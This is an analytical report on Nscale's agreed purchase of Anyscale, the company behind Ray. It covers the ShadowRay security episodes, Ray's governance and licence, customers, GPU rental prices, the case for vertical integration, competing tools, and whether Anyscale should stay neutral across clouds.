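In late 2023, researchers reported this and four other weaknesses to Anyscale. Anyscale quickly dealt with the other four but disputed this one, which it called "an expected behavior and a product feature", as VentureBeat reported. Ray exists to run the code its users send it, and Anyscale argued that only trusted people should be able to reach a cluster. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed the weakness anyway. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces the entry, including Anyscale's position that Ray is meant only for a "strictly controlled network environment".

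In March 2024 the Israeli firm Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using exposed clusters for months. The attacks, which it named ShadowRay, had compromised thousands of servers, according to The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*. The attackers could get at passwords and access keys as well as computing power. Anyscale kept its view of the design but released a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. It told VentureBeat that it had "moved quickly" after the reports of malicious activity.

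A second wave followed in November 2025, when a group used Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. Those servers had not necessarily been hacked, and part of the rise must come from Ray's growing popularity. Still, a great many users had plainly missed the advice to keep their clusters private.

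Ray 2.52.0, released that same autumn, can require programs to present a token, a secret string of characters, before the cluster accepts their requests. The check was optional, and an advisory in GitLab's database recommends turning it on. Another researcher objected that it should have been on by default, and the complaint received its own catalogue entry. The catalogue's administrators later rejected that entry, saying that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the entry conflicted with the earlier one (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*).

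Anyscale thus won the argument over that entry, and it had stated its assumption about private networks in Ray's documentation. But a stricter default would have protected people who never read the documentation, though it would have somewhat inconvenienced those who already had a private network. The episode also gives smaller teams a reason to pay for a managed service, since teams with nobody to look after a cluster are the most likely to leave it open.

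### The transfer to the PyTorch Foundation

Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation on 22 October 2025. The foundation already hosted PyTorch, vLLM and DeepSpeed, a tool for training large models. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that also hosts Linux and Kubernetes. By the time Ray joined, the Linux Foundation had counted more than 237 million downloads of it. Downloads indicate interest but don't show how many people use Ray, because an automated system may download the same package thousands of times.

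TFiR, a technology news site, describes the move as a transfer of Ray's ownership to a neutral body, intended to encourage wider adoption. "Ownership" can mean several things in open-source software, but the clearest change was to governance. Ray became a project of the foundation, and Anyscale could no longer present it as its own. Neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor the founders' post covers Ray's trademark. The Linux Foundation normally takes over the names of projects it hosts, so it probably holds this one, but a buyer's lawyers would want to confirm that in the agreement.

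The transfer changed little about who may use the code, because Ray already had a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. The licence lets anyone run, copy, change and sell Ray, including in closed-source products, provided they keep the copyright notices, include the licence and mark the files they have changed. Contributors also license to users any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. The licence does not grant trademark rights, so a competitor may sell a service built on Ray but cannot present itself as the official Ray company.

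Apache 2.0 also allows Anyscale to keep the source code of its Runtime private. Other companies can do the same, so a GPU cloud could build its own faster version of Ray without releasing the code.

A company that controls open-source software can normally put later versions under a stricter licence. HashiCorp did this in 2023 with Terraform, its popular tool for setting up cloud machines, so competitors continued the last free version under another name. The foundation's role makes such a change much less likely for Ray, whoever owns Anyscale. Copies people already have would remain free in any case.

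The acquisition would give Nscale influence over Ray's development. Patience counts Ray's core maintainers, the engineers who review and approve changes, among the staff who would move to Nscale. Anyscale has promised to train more outside contributors and to "seek to expand project governance", which suggests that its own staff still have a large share in governing the project. Nscale could therefore decide what many of Ray's most experienced developers work on, though it would lose most of this influence if they resigned. Engineers at other companies have also worked on Ray, including its support for new chips, its placement of tasks according to a cluster's network layout and its connection to Kubernetes. Nscale could not stop other companies from developing Ray in a different direction.

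### Customers and users

In its publicity, Anyscale often lists companies that use Ray alongside its paying customers, and the two groups are easy to confuse. Albergotti's headline, for example, calls Anyscale a "software provider for OpenAI". OpenAI used Ray to train GPT-4, according to Anyscale (2024), but it could have done so without paying Anyscale.

Nscale named Coinbase, Runway and Bedrock Robotics when it announced the purchase, and The Next Web describes all three as customers that come with the deal. Anyscale's product page, *The Best Place to Build and Run AI with Ray*, also displays the logos of the design service Canva, the note-taking company Notion, the marketing firm Attentive and the recruitment site Handshake. These are probably customers too, though the logos don't show how much they spend. Blockchain News names Wayve, which develops self-driving software, and Xoople, which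 processes satellite images, as users of Anyscale on Azure.

The list of Ray users is longer and includes better-known companies. Pinterest was running 5,000 training jobs a month on Ray in 2024, and Ant Group was using it to answer more than a million requests a second. Amazon had used it on exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Nishihara and colleagues mention xAI, Apple, Netflix, ByteDance, JPMorgan and BMW among the companies whose use of Ray featured at its 2025 conference. Developers have also used Ray to build several recent AI model families, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Microsoft's MAI. Some of these companies may have contracts with Anyscale, but their use of Ray doesn't show that they do.

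Ray's popularity still helps Anyscale, since every engineer who learns Ray at one company is a possible customer at the next. But the biggest users are the least likely to pay, because they have the engineers to run Ray themselves, as Amazon did.

### Revenue growth

Reuters notes that the 70% quarterly growth figure comes from the Anyscale founders' post of 30 July 2026. If revenue grew at that rate for a full year, it would increase more than eightfold.

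Without a published revenue base, the percentage could describe growth from $2 million to $3.4 million or from $20 million to $34 million. A single quarter can also mislead when customers pay by usage, because one company's large training run may raise revenue for three months and then end. Revenue from Anyscale's hosted version includes payment for GPUs as well as software, and Anyscale has to pass much of that money on to the GPU suppliers.

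An earlier growth figure had a similar problem. When Melkote joined in July 2024, the press release referred to "a year of 4x revenue growth", as if it had already happened. But in its post about the appointment, Anyscale wrote that it was "on track to quadruple revenue this year", which is a forecast. Anyscale gave no starting amount then either.

### What comes with the company

A buyer of Anyscale gets:

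- the platform, including the control plane and the private code of the Anyscale Runtime
- the paying customers and the revenue from them
- about 200 staff, including Ray's core maintainers, for as long as they stay
- the Anyscale brand and, through the maintainers, a strong influence on Ray.

It does not get:

- ownership of Ray or, most likely, its trademark
- the right to withdraw Ray's licence or to stop competitors from selling services built on it
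- any income from companies that run free Ray themselves
- a commitment from Anyscale's customers to rent the buyer's GPUs.

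## The companies' case: one supplier from electricity to trained model

When Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale, it had been calling itself "vertically integrated" for two years, a term for a company that owns several successive stages of its production. Nscale's earlier purchases had brought it factory-built data centres, land and plans for power plants. Anyscale would add software that customers use directly.

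### From mining coins to renting GPUs

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne, and its founder, Josh Payne, once worked in coal mining, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by running computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles. Competitors can all buy much the same computers, so profit depends heavily on cheap electricity. Miners therefore look for sites with large power connections, which AI data centres also need. But specialised mining machines generally can't run AI models, so the company needed new chips and customers when it turned to AI in early 2024. Arkon still exists, and Rijo reports that a new holding company became the parent of both Arkon and the Nscale business in May 2026.

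In July 2024 Nscale bought Kontena, which builds modular data centres in a factory, with power and cooling equipment for dense racks of GPUs, and delivers them to the site. Nscale said this would be faster and cheaper than ordinary construction. It then had one 60-megawatt data centre in Norway and plans for more than 500 megawatts on undeveloped sites in the United States. Payne called the purchase "an important step towards our goal of vertical integration", although the same press release already described Nscale as "fully vertically integrated".

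In March 2026 Nscale announced a much more ambitious purchase, an agreement to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation (Nscale, 2026). The company's main asset was the Monarch Compute Campus, a site of up to 2,250 acres in West Virginia. The state had certified the site as a microgrid, a local power system that can run without the public grid. A connection to the public grid can take years to arrange, so a data centre with its own generators may open much sooner. Nscale expected the first 2 gigawatts by mid-2028 and about 8 gigawatts in 2031. The seller's staff were to join a new Nscale power division in Houston.

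Software was part of Nscale's plan before it acquired Anyscale. When Nscale raised $1.1 billion in September 2025, Payne said AI depended on "the data centres, the GPUs, and the software to orchestrate them" (MergerLinks, *Aker led a $1.1bn Series B round in Nscale*, 2025). Orchestration software assigns jobs to machines and keeps those jobs running. Nscale also listed "orchestration software" among its products when it raised $2 billion in March 2026.

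Nscale's earlier purchases supply buildings and power, which it has to get from someone, so owning the suppliers may save time and money on every site. Nscale can run a data centre without Anyscale, so this purchase pays off only if the software attracts customers, supports higher prices or gets more work from the machines.

### The software Nscale already had

Nscale has two main sources of revenue, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Large customers reserve whole clusters by subscription. Smaller ones can send requests to a model that Nscale keeps running and pay for each token (a word or part of a word). Anyscale sold a similar service until 2024.

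Nscale also offers fine-tuning. Sacra's *Nscale shifts from GPUs to tooling* describes how a customer uploads examples, chooses the settings, monitors the model's error during training and exports the result. The service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model's numbers unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. For a table in the model that is 4,096 numbers wide and 4,096 high, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add two narrow tables totaling about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. This makes fine-tuning cheap enough to sell as a routine service.

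Nscale installs and maintains Kubernetes or Slurm for customers who want to run their own programs. It also has a tool that helps developers write better prompts, the instructions they give to a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026).

This range suits customers with a standard task or a strong engineering team, but it leaves a wide gap between the two. A robotics company that wants to train its own model on video from its machines, for example, has to decode the video, pick out useful scenes, train the model, test it in simulation and repeat the process with new recordings. A ready-made fine-tuning service doesn't cover most of that. With Kubernetes or Slurm, the company would still have to connect the stages itself, or install and maintain the free version of Ray. Anyscale sells a managed service that connects the stages.

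Nscale's own product and technology costs also rose, from $7.9 million in the first half of 2025 to $51.3 million in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo. These costs may well include work other than software, but at the 2026 rate, Anyscale's reported price would pay for about 16 years of them. By that comparison, Nscale needs to gain time, experienced staff and customers, as well as code, to justify the purchase.

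### What the executives argue

In Nscale's announcement, Payne said that "most infrastructure providers just buy GPUs and rent them", whereas Nscale builds and owns "every layer". Anyscale would add the services AI teams use to run their work, so customers could process data, train models and use them "all in one place".

Melkote argues that companies are moving from using other people's AI to building their own, and that to do this well they need software and infrastructure "designed together". The Next Web reports that Dan Bathurst, Nscale's head of product, described the company to engineers as a "one-stop shop" where they could train, fine-tune and run their models.

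The argument is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose the robotics company rents its GPUs from one supplier and its software from another, and a training run slows to half its usual speed. The cause could be a bad network cable, a poor choice of machines or a mistake in the company's own code. Each supplier can see only part of the system and has some reason to suspect the other's part. A single supplier could look at all of it, fix the fault and change the scheduler to avoid a repeat. It would also be paid for the whole job, so it could afford to give up some profit on the software to fill its GPUs, or the reverse.

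The combined company would own much of the chain, but not Payne's "every layer". The GPUs are a large exception. Nscale buys them from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder. According to Dina, Nscale told investors that Nvidia has no obligation to provide "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". The 2-gigawatt power supply in West Virginia was still about two years away when Payne spoke, and Ray belongs to an outside project.

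### GPU rental as a commodity

The business argument for moving into software is that GPU rental is a commodity business. Buyers see little difference between sellers of a commodity, such as wheat or crude oil, so they choose mainly on price, and competition squeezes the sellers' profits. BTW Media, a technology news outlet, says software might change this because a team that has built its data processing, monitoring and access rules around one platform would have to test everything again if it switched, so it couldn't choose a new supplier on hourly rates alone.

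Rental prices in late 2026 suggest that profits from renting out GPUs were not falling. On 7 September, an H100, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier, according to an index from the computing marketplace Ornn reported in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Older chips normally get cheaper as newer ones appear, but companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips had turned back to the H100. For a machine with eight H100s rented all year, the increase would be worth about $41,000, and an owner that had already bought the machine would keep nearly all of it.

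Ten days later the GPU cloud Nebius announced higher list prices for all its main Nvidia chips, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* in the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. The increases ranged from 17% for the H100 to 21% for the B300, a Blackwell chip. Futurum, the research firm where Patience works, also noted higher prices for older GPUs in CoreWeave's third-quarter results.

Other readings were less dramatic. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that advertised H100 prices in mid-October had a median of $3.53, compared with $2.74 on an index of actual transactions. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, another Blackwell chip, at $9.52. H100 and H200 prices also rose that week.

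| Date in 2026 | Kind of price | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Ornn rental index | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
| To 30 September | Nebius list price | $3.85 | $4.50 | $7.15 | $7.85 |
| From 1 October | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| Mid-October | Transaction index | $2.74 | – | – | – |
| 12–18 October | Median of 36 advertised prices | $3.53 | – | – | – |
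| 28 November | Implied market price | – | – | $9.52 | $10.85 |

*US dollars per GPU per hour.*

These figures measure different things, so the rows don't form a single trend. For example, the H100 figure for October is lower than September's, but it comes from a different kind of index. Prices also moved a lot within weeks, with the H100 ranging from about $2.50 to more than $3 in the 30 days before Ornn's September reading.

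This evidence shows that thin margins were not the pressing problem in late 2026, at least for companies with GPUs free to rent. It doesn't prove that GPUs aren't a commodity, since a shortage can also double the price of a commodity such as oil. The companies' argument is about what happens when supply catches up. Patience, who makes the same argument, expects the advantage to shift towards better platforms as GPUs become more plentiful. Nobody knows when that will happen, and Nscale could meanwhile be paying for software to solve a problem it doesn't yet have.

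GPUs may also be less interchangeable than the argument assumes. On 7 December EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reported Elon Musk's view that rents for large clusters with fast connections were rising sharply. Prices were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that didn't need such connections. Musk's companies run some of the largest clusters in the world, so his opinion is informed, but he also has an interest in the market. If he is right, a GPU cloud can already charge more for large, well-connected clusters, which competitors find hard to supply, and it could do this by building them well, whether or not it owned Anyscale.

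Nscale's results don't show whether renting GPUs is profitable. In the first half of 2026, its direct costs were $189.6 million before depreciation, against revenue of $140.6 million. But a company growing this quickly pays for staff, power and buildings before customers are using them, so a mature site could do much better. Most of Nscale's future revenue will come from long contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic. If those contracts fix the price, as long contracts often do, Nscale will gain less from a GPU shortage and lose less from a glut than a company that rents by the hour.

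BTW Media points out that Anyscale's margins are unknown too. Software usually has high margins, but the price of Anyscale's hosted version also has to cover rented GPUs. If Nscale has GPUs to spare, it could supply them itself and keep the difference between the rental price and its own costs.

### Software and machines designed together

Melkote's technical claim is sound in principle. GPUs in the same rack can usually exchange data much faster than GPUs in different racks. Suppose eight GPUs in one rack share a model, and each step takes 12 milliseconds: 10 for calculation and 2 for exchanging results. If the scheduler splits the group between two racks and the exchange takes ten times as long, each step takes 30 milliseconds. The GPUs then do only 40% as much work in the same time, although a simple monitor might show all of them in use.

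A scheduler that has a map of the racks can avoid this. It can also keep jobs away from a machine whose memory has started producing errors, or move a job before planned maintenance. Anyscale says it will work with Nscale to "directly optimize Ray for cutting-edge accelerator and data center architectures". Accelerators are GPUs and other chips built for AI calculations.

BTW Media accepts the engineering argument but doubts that it requires a purchase. Cloud providers already publish machine-readable details of their network layout and chips, and independent contributors use them to improve scheduling. Two separate companies could also sign an agreement to share more. The case for ownership therefore depends on information or cooperation that such an agreement wouldn't provide. For example, Nscale might hesitate to give an outsider its full failure records, which would reveal how often its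 equipment breaks. Engineers in one company could also change the data-centre design to suit the software, which is hard to arrange with a supplier who has many other customers.

This would have to bring a noticeable gain over a good scheduler that uses published information, and the companies have released no test of it. The Next Web repeats Anyscale's claim that its platform can cut the total cost of AI work by up to 90%, but the comparison is with a collection of separate software tools and does not involve Nscale's data centres. A useful test would run the same job with Anyscale on Nscale's machines and on another cloud with the same chips, and report the time, the cost and the number of failed attempts. BTW Media suggests similar measures, plus the time a job spends waiting to start.

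Nscale can't carry out that test until the platform runs on its GPUs. Joint design is a reasonable engineering plan and might do well in the test, but it has no results yet.

### One place for every stage

Bathurst's one-stop shop would save customers some work. A team that prepares data on one cloud and trains on another has to copy the data between them. Copying 500 terabytes takes more than four and a half days at 10 gigabits a second, and 11 hours even at 100 gigabits. The team also has to manage two sets of passwords, permissions and bills. Reinforcement learning switches between stages so often that using separate suppliers may be impractical.

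But many companies already keep their data with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and can prepare it, train a model and run the model there using services all three sell. Anyscale's platform also runs on those clouds. To move to Nscale, these companies would have to copy their existing data, then either keep copying new data or move the systems that produce it. Nscale's offer makes more sense for a new company, or for a project so large that cheaper or more readily available GPUs outweigh the trouble of moving.

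According to Sacra's *Nscale following hyperscaler playbook*, customers choose a supplier for training mainly on price and control of the hardware, and a supplier for inference on reliability and tools. A GPU cloud with good software has a better chance of keeping a customer when a model goes from training into daily use. That matters to Nscale because training ends, but a popular model may need GPUs for years.

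Sacra also sees an opening among regulated customers, such as banks and public bodies, that must control where their data goes. Nscale can offer them computing in Europe or equipment on their own premises. Few American clouds can offer as much control over data as a European-owned supplier, and Anyscale would let these customers do more with the machines. This may be the best market for a single supplier, although neither company gave it much attention in July.

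Nscale hasn't said how many of its customers use more than one of its services, which would be a fair early test of the companies' case. If customers who fine-tune a model on Nscale usually run it elsewhere, the convenience of a single supplier can't be worth much to them.

### The customers Anyscale would bring

Nscale also expects Anyscale to widen its customer base. According to BTW Media, buyers of plain GPU clusters usually know how to run them, while Anyscale's customers want to train and run models without building all the underlying software. Patience thinks customers such as Coinbase and Runway give Nscale "immediate validation" outside its existing market.

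Well-known customers help a sales team but do little to change where Nscale's money comes from. Of its $103.4 billion in contracts at the end of August, only about $15 billion was certain to come from customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic. To cut those two companies' share from 85% to 75%, Nscale would have to sign about $14.5 billion in contracts with others, nearly nine times the reported price of Anyscale. Companies that buy a software platform don't normally commit that much, though a few might eventually, as Runway could if it trained very large video models.

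Anyscale's customers would also have to choose Nscale's GPUs, and the shortage makes that more likely. A company that can't get enough H100s from its current cloud may welcome the extra capacity that Anyscale has promised from Nscale. In late 2026, this argument is stronger than the one about commodity prices, which depends on the opposite market conditions.

However, Nscale has promised most of its future GPUs to other customers. The GPUs it had running in September were all in Europe, and the large West Virginia deployment is for Microsoft. European GPUs are fine for training and for work that can wait, but they are less suitable for an American company whose users expect instant replies, because every request and reply would have to cross the Atlantic. Nscale hasn't disclosed how many GPUs it will set aside for Anyscale's customers or when.

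### Integration since July

The companies' most definite promise about the combined product is that customers will be able to run Anyscale on Nscale's cloud "over time". SiliconANGLE reports that Nscale plans to sell Anyscale's software alongside its own management tools, which suggests that the software won't replace Nscale's managed Kubernetes and Slurm. Keeping both would be sensible, because Ray runs on top of them. The two companies' services for fine-tuning and running models overlap more, and Nscale hasn't said whether it will merge them.

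A basic version needn't take long, because the Anyscale operator already works with customers' Kubernetes clusters. Engineers would still have to connect storage, user accounts and billing, and test the result on Nscale's hardware. The scheduling improvements Melkote has in mind would take much longer, because they require detailed information about each data centre and changes to Ray itself. The companies could therefore offer "Anyscale on Nscale" for sale well before they had designed anything together.

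As of early December there was no public sign of a joint product, a launch date or a named leader for the combined software business. BTW Media found no integration budget and no bonuses to keep key staff, which buyers often offer. The absence of news reveals little while the sale is pending, because US antitrust law restricts how far a buyer can take control of another company before any required waiting period ends. The two could plan their integration but had to keep competing and selling separately. Nscale may also have given more detail about its plans in its listing documents than in its press releases.

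Staff departures would be an early warning, and Patience lists them first among the things to watch. Ray's core maintainers could easily find work at almost any AI company, and Nscale has no obvious way to replace them with people who know Ray as well.

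## The objection that free, portable software gives no exclusive advantage

The day after the announcement, Patience argued that buying Anyscale would not by itself give Nscale a "defensible moat", an advantage competitors can't easily copy. Ray runs on any cloud, and Anyscale's customers can still choose theirs, so Nscale's cloud just becomes one more option. Patience thinks this policy is right, because tying Ray's users to one cloud would drive away the developers who made Ray valuable. But the policy also means that competitors lose nothing when the sale closes.

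The purchase has little effect on some of the largest Ray users. *Ray Summit 2026* (Wang, 2026) describes Spotify's AI platform, which trains models with Ray on Google's Kubernetes service and uses more than a million GPU-hours a month. At $3 per GPU-hour, that computing costs over $3 million a month, and owning Anyscale gives Nscale no claim on that money. Capital One uses the free Ray operator to train a model of financial transactions on 64 GPUs.

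The objection is weaker for the Anyscale Runtime and the control plane, because Nscale would own them and could in principle offer them only on its own machines, though it has promised not to. How much advantage Nscale gives up by keeping that promise depends on what other clouds already offer and how easily customers could do without Anyscale.

### Anyscale on other companies' clouds

Anyscale's closest partnership is with Microsoft. Anyscale opened a private trial on Azure in November 2025 and expected a general release in 2026. In June 2026 it announced a public preview, which any Azure customer in certain regions could try (Anyscale, 2026). Customers reach it through the Azure website and sign in with their Microsoft accounts.

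In June, according to Microsoft, the preview came without a guaranteed level of service and lacked several parts of the ordinary platform, including job queues, budgets and the services that keep a model running. It also worked only with Azure's own Kubernetes clusters, so customers who bought Anyscale this way couldn't add machines from Nscale. Microsoft was still advertising the product in late November, but it isn't clear whether the general release has happened.

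Wheatley (2026) reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Microsoft had cancelled a UK data-centre project with Nscale in October. Microsoft kept Anyscale on Azure after that, so it seems to treat its relationships with the two companies separately.

Microsoft could also manage without Anyscale. According to Anyscale, several hundred companies were already running the free version of Ray on Azure's Kubernetes service when the partnership began. Microsoft has since released TauGrid, a free package that combines the Ray operator with a job queue, GPU health checks and a single tool for submitting work and collecting results. TauGrid covers part of what Anyscale charges for, though it may have nothing to do with the sale.

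Google is both a partner and a competitor of Anyscale. It sells its own managed Ray on the AI platform formerly called Vertex AI, and Google Cloud says the service can add and remove machines as demand changes. *Simplifying AI Development at scale* (Monroy and Melkote, 2025) announced that the two companies would combine RayTurbo with Google's Kubernetes service. *Scaling Ray Serve LLM on GKE* (Peterson and Eicher, June 2026) described their joint work to make Ray Serve faster for language models.

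This cooperation continued after the sale agreement. On 25 August, *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* (Moritz, Kim and Zhang, 2026) introduced a tool for running AI-written code. Such code may be faulty or harmful, so the tool runs it in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. Each sandbox is a Ray actor, so Ray can place it on a suitable machine and reserve processors and memory for it. Google supplied gVisor, the program that separates the code from the rest of the machine. *Google Cloud & Anyscale launch Ray sandboxing tool* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the tool is still experimental.

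The sandbox illustrates Patience's point. Anyscale's engineers helped build it for a need that reinforcement-learning teams have, and it became part of free Ray in version 2.58. Nscale's competitors can offer it to customers without paying Nscale or Anyscale.

Amazon introduced a managed form of Ray in 2023 as part of Glue, its data-preparation service. Anyscale also runs on Amazon's cloud. In April 2026, Anyscale (2026) added support for two new types of Amazon machine and two of Google's. In May, Anyscale (2026) finished monitoring dashboards for the Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

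All three hyperscalers also sell AI services that don't require Ray. Futurum Group's *Can Anyscale on Azure Redefine Enterprise AI Control and Scale* names Amazon's SageMaker and Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as competitors, but finds that few such services are both as flexible as Ray and closely integrated with the cloud. Google's managed Ray comes close to offering both, so Anyscale has less of an advantage on Google Cloud than on Azure.

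The sale is most awkward for the other GPU clouds that offer Anyscale, because they would now be sending customers to a product that a direct competitor is about to own. Nebius formed a partnership to offer Anyscale's managed Ray on its machines. CoreWeave also offers Anyscale, and cites access control, single sign-on and usage limits as reasons to choose it over running free Ray on CoreWeave's Kubernetes service.

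It isn't clear whether either arrangement has changed since July. In September Anyscale still planned to attend Fully Connected, a conference associated with Weights & Biases, which CoreWeave owns. But Anyscale's promise for after the closing covers only "all major cloud providers", and it didn't say whether CoreWeave and Nebius count as major.

### What could replace Ray

A company that distrusts Nscale could drop Anyscale and keep using Ray, which is free. It might also want to replace Ray if it thought Nscale had too much influence over the project. Replacing Ray would be harder for some jobs than for others.

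| Job | Main substitutes | What they leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model on many GPUs | PyTorch's own launcher, with Slurm or Kubernetes | Preparing data on separate CPU machines |
| Processing large tables and text | Spark, Dask | Keeping GPUs supplied in jobs that mix processors |
| Answering requests with language models | llm-d, Dynamo | Other kinds of model and custom steps between models |
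| Sharing GPUs among teams | Kueue, KAI Scheduler | Dividing the work inside each job |
| Reinforcement learning | Monarch | Replacing the many existing tools built on Ray |

Spark is the usual choice for large tables, and Dask spreads Python's common data tools over several machines. Ray is better suited than either to a job that constantly passes video from CPUs to GPUs. A bank that mainly processes transactions might prefer Spark, especially if its engineers already know it.

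Ray Serve faces more competition in serving language models than it used to. The open-source program llm-d runs many copies of a model on Kubernetes and can send a request to the copy that already has the earlier part of the conversation in memory, so that part doesn't have to be processed again. It can also use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers. Google Cloud supports llm-d on its own AI chips as well as on Nvidia's. Nvidia's Dynamo does similar work. A company that only needs to serve one large language model can use either program without Ray Serve.

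Other tools compete more with Anyscale's platform than with Ray. NVIDIA has released the KAI Scheduler, which divides a Kubernetes cluster's GPUs among jobs, under the same permissive licence as Ray. It has also given the Kubernetes community the software that programs use to request NVIDIA GPUs, and is developing it further with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. In a July post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, NVIDIA said it wanted GPU work to become as routine on Kubernetes as any other work. The same post reports that only 7% of organisations deploy AI models daily (CNCF, 2026). If Kubernetes becomes easier to use for AI, customers will have fewer problems that they would pay Anyscale to solve.

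Ray is hardest to replace in reinforcement learning. Mitchell lists five popular training tools that depend on it, including Nvidia's NeMo-RL and the open-source veRL and SkyRL. Periodic Labs, which is building an AI scientist, uses other software for training and inference and has written much of its own, but still coordinates everything with Ray. The closest substitute is Monarch, which Meta released in October 2025. Much like Ray, it lets one Python program direct processes across a cluster. But a team that switched would have to rewrite or give up tools it already uses.

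Reinforcement learning is therefore the strongest reason to expect companies to keep using Ray. But it doesn't give Nscale an exclusive advantage, because competitors can run the same tools on their own GPUs.

### The choice between neutrality and favouring Nscale

If Anyscale treats every cloud alike, its software gives Nscale little that competitors don't also get. But reserving Anyscale's best features for Nscale's own cloud would give customers on other clouds, and the partners who bring them in, a reason to leave.

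Nscale could favour itself without breaking its promises. The companies have said that the platform will run on other clouds, but they have not said that it will cost the same there, run as fast or get new features on the same day. Nscale could, for example, include the software free with its GPUs or release Runtime improvements on its own machines first. Patience suggests watching whether Nscale includes Anyscale in its own prices or keeps selling it separately.

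Spheron, which sells GPU computing and so has an interest in the matter, argues that the risk to customers lies in Anyscale's hosted control plane, not in Ray. A team's cluster, contract and console will be the same the day after the closing, but Anyscale will have a new owner. If the control plane still collects usage records as it did in 2024, Nscale could learn how much computing CoreWeave's customers use through Anyscale, and when. Nscale could keep those records from its sales staff, but in July neither company mentioned doing so.

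Without Anyscale's accounts, only invented figures can illustrate how each choice would affect revenue. Suppose Anyscale has 100 customers, and each pays it $1 million a year for software and pays other clouds $5 million a year for GPUs. After direct costs, Anyscale keeps 70 cents of each dollar it earns from software, and Nscale keeps 20 cents of each dollar it earns from GPUs. If Anyscale stays neutral, all the customers stay and five move their GPU work to Nscale. If Nscale favours its own cloud, 15 move their GPU work to Nscale but 30 leave Anyscale.

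| Invented example, per year | Anyscale stays neutral | Nscale favours its own cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Anyscale customers | 100 | 70 |
| Customers renting GPUs from Nscale | 5 | 15 |
| Software revenue | $100m | $70m |
| GPU revenue | $25m | $75m |
| Total revenue | $125m | $145m |
| Left after direct costs | $75m | $64m |

Here, favouring Nscale raises revenue by $20 million but lowers profit by $11 million. Nscale gains $1 million in profit from each customer who moves and loses $700,000 from each one who leaves, so the policy would raise profit only if Nscale lost fewer than about 1.4 customers for every extra one it moved. A company about to sell shares might be tempted to adopt the policy anyway, since investors in young companies often pay more attention to revenue than to profit.

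The example assumes that Nscale's GPUs would otherwise be idle. In a shortage like the one in late 2026, Nscale could rent them to someone else for the same price, so moving Anyscale's customers to its own cloud would not increase its GPU revenue. Favouring its own cloud would then cost it $30 million in software revenue. Nscale would be more tempted to do this in a glut, when it had idle GPUs. But other clouds would be cutting their prices too, and customers could easily find an alternative.

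The amounts also matter less as Nscale grows. The $145 million in the example is slightly more than the revenue Rijo reports for Nscale in the first half of 2026. But if Nscale delivered the contracts it had signed by August evenly over ten years, its revenue would be more than $10 billion a year, and $145 million would be less than 1.5% of that. Nscale would then have little to gain from pressing Anyscale's customers to move. A neutral Anyscale could keep growing on every cloud, and that growth is much of what Nscale is paying for.

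Neutrality therefore looks like the better policy for now, and the companies have promised it. The promise would be most at risk if GPU prices fell while Nscale had large new sites to fill.

### Engineers, joint design and a neutral product

Patience's own reply is that the value lies in Anyscale's engineers, who know how large AI jobs behave in daily use and could design the software and the data centres together. Patience thinks that winning even a small share of the jobs that need this integration would be a significant success for Nscale.

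Nvidia has measured one gain of this kind. Wang reports that Nvidia used Ray to coordinate more than 3,000 GPUs while training its largest Nemotron model. It sped up reinforcement learning by 13% by keeping the actors that communicated most within the same group of closely connected GPUs. A job that had taken 100 hours would take about 88 on the same hardware and with the same model.

The result supports joint design but doesn't show that Nscale needed to buy Anyscale. Nvidia got the gain as a user of Ray, on GB300 systems that it sells to many clouds. Anyscale says Nscale was among the first to run these systems at scale. Nscale might therefore find such improvements early, but other clouds with the same equipment could soon copy any that were added to the free version of Ray.

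Some Ray expertise also exists outside Anyscale. Microsoft's AI team found that Ray slowed down on very large jobs because one component had to handle messages from too many processes. With 32,000 worker processes, starting the actors took 89 seconds. The team wrote a program called RELAY that groups the messages, which cut this to under 35 seconds. Anyscale has the greatest concentration of Ray experts, but a large cloud company can train or hire its own.

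Nscale's best chance of a lasting advantage comes from its private failure records and from data centres designed around the software, because competitors can't get either from Ray's source code. This is a narrower benefit than the companies' phrase "full-stack AI hyperscaler" suggests.

A neutral product can also bring Nscale customers without locking them in. The drug-discovery company Recursion runs part of its work on Anyscale and decides where to send each job according to cost, available machines and the location of the data. If Nscale has GPUs free at a good price, a customer like that can try them for one job without rewriting the program. This is a much easier sale than persuading a company to move everything.

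Because the software is portable, a customer who can easily move to Nscale can also easily leave. Nscale would still have to win each job on price, availability and reliability. Owning Anyscale would mainly help it find these customers and learn what they need.

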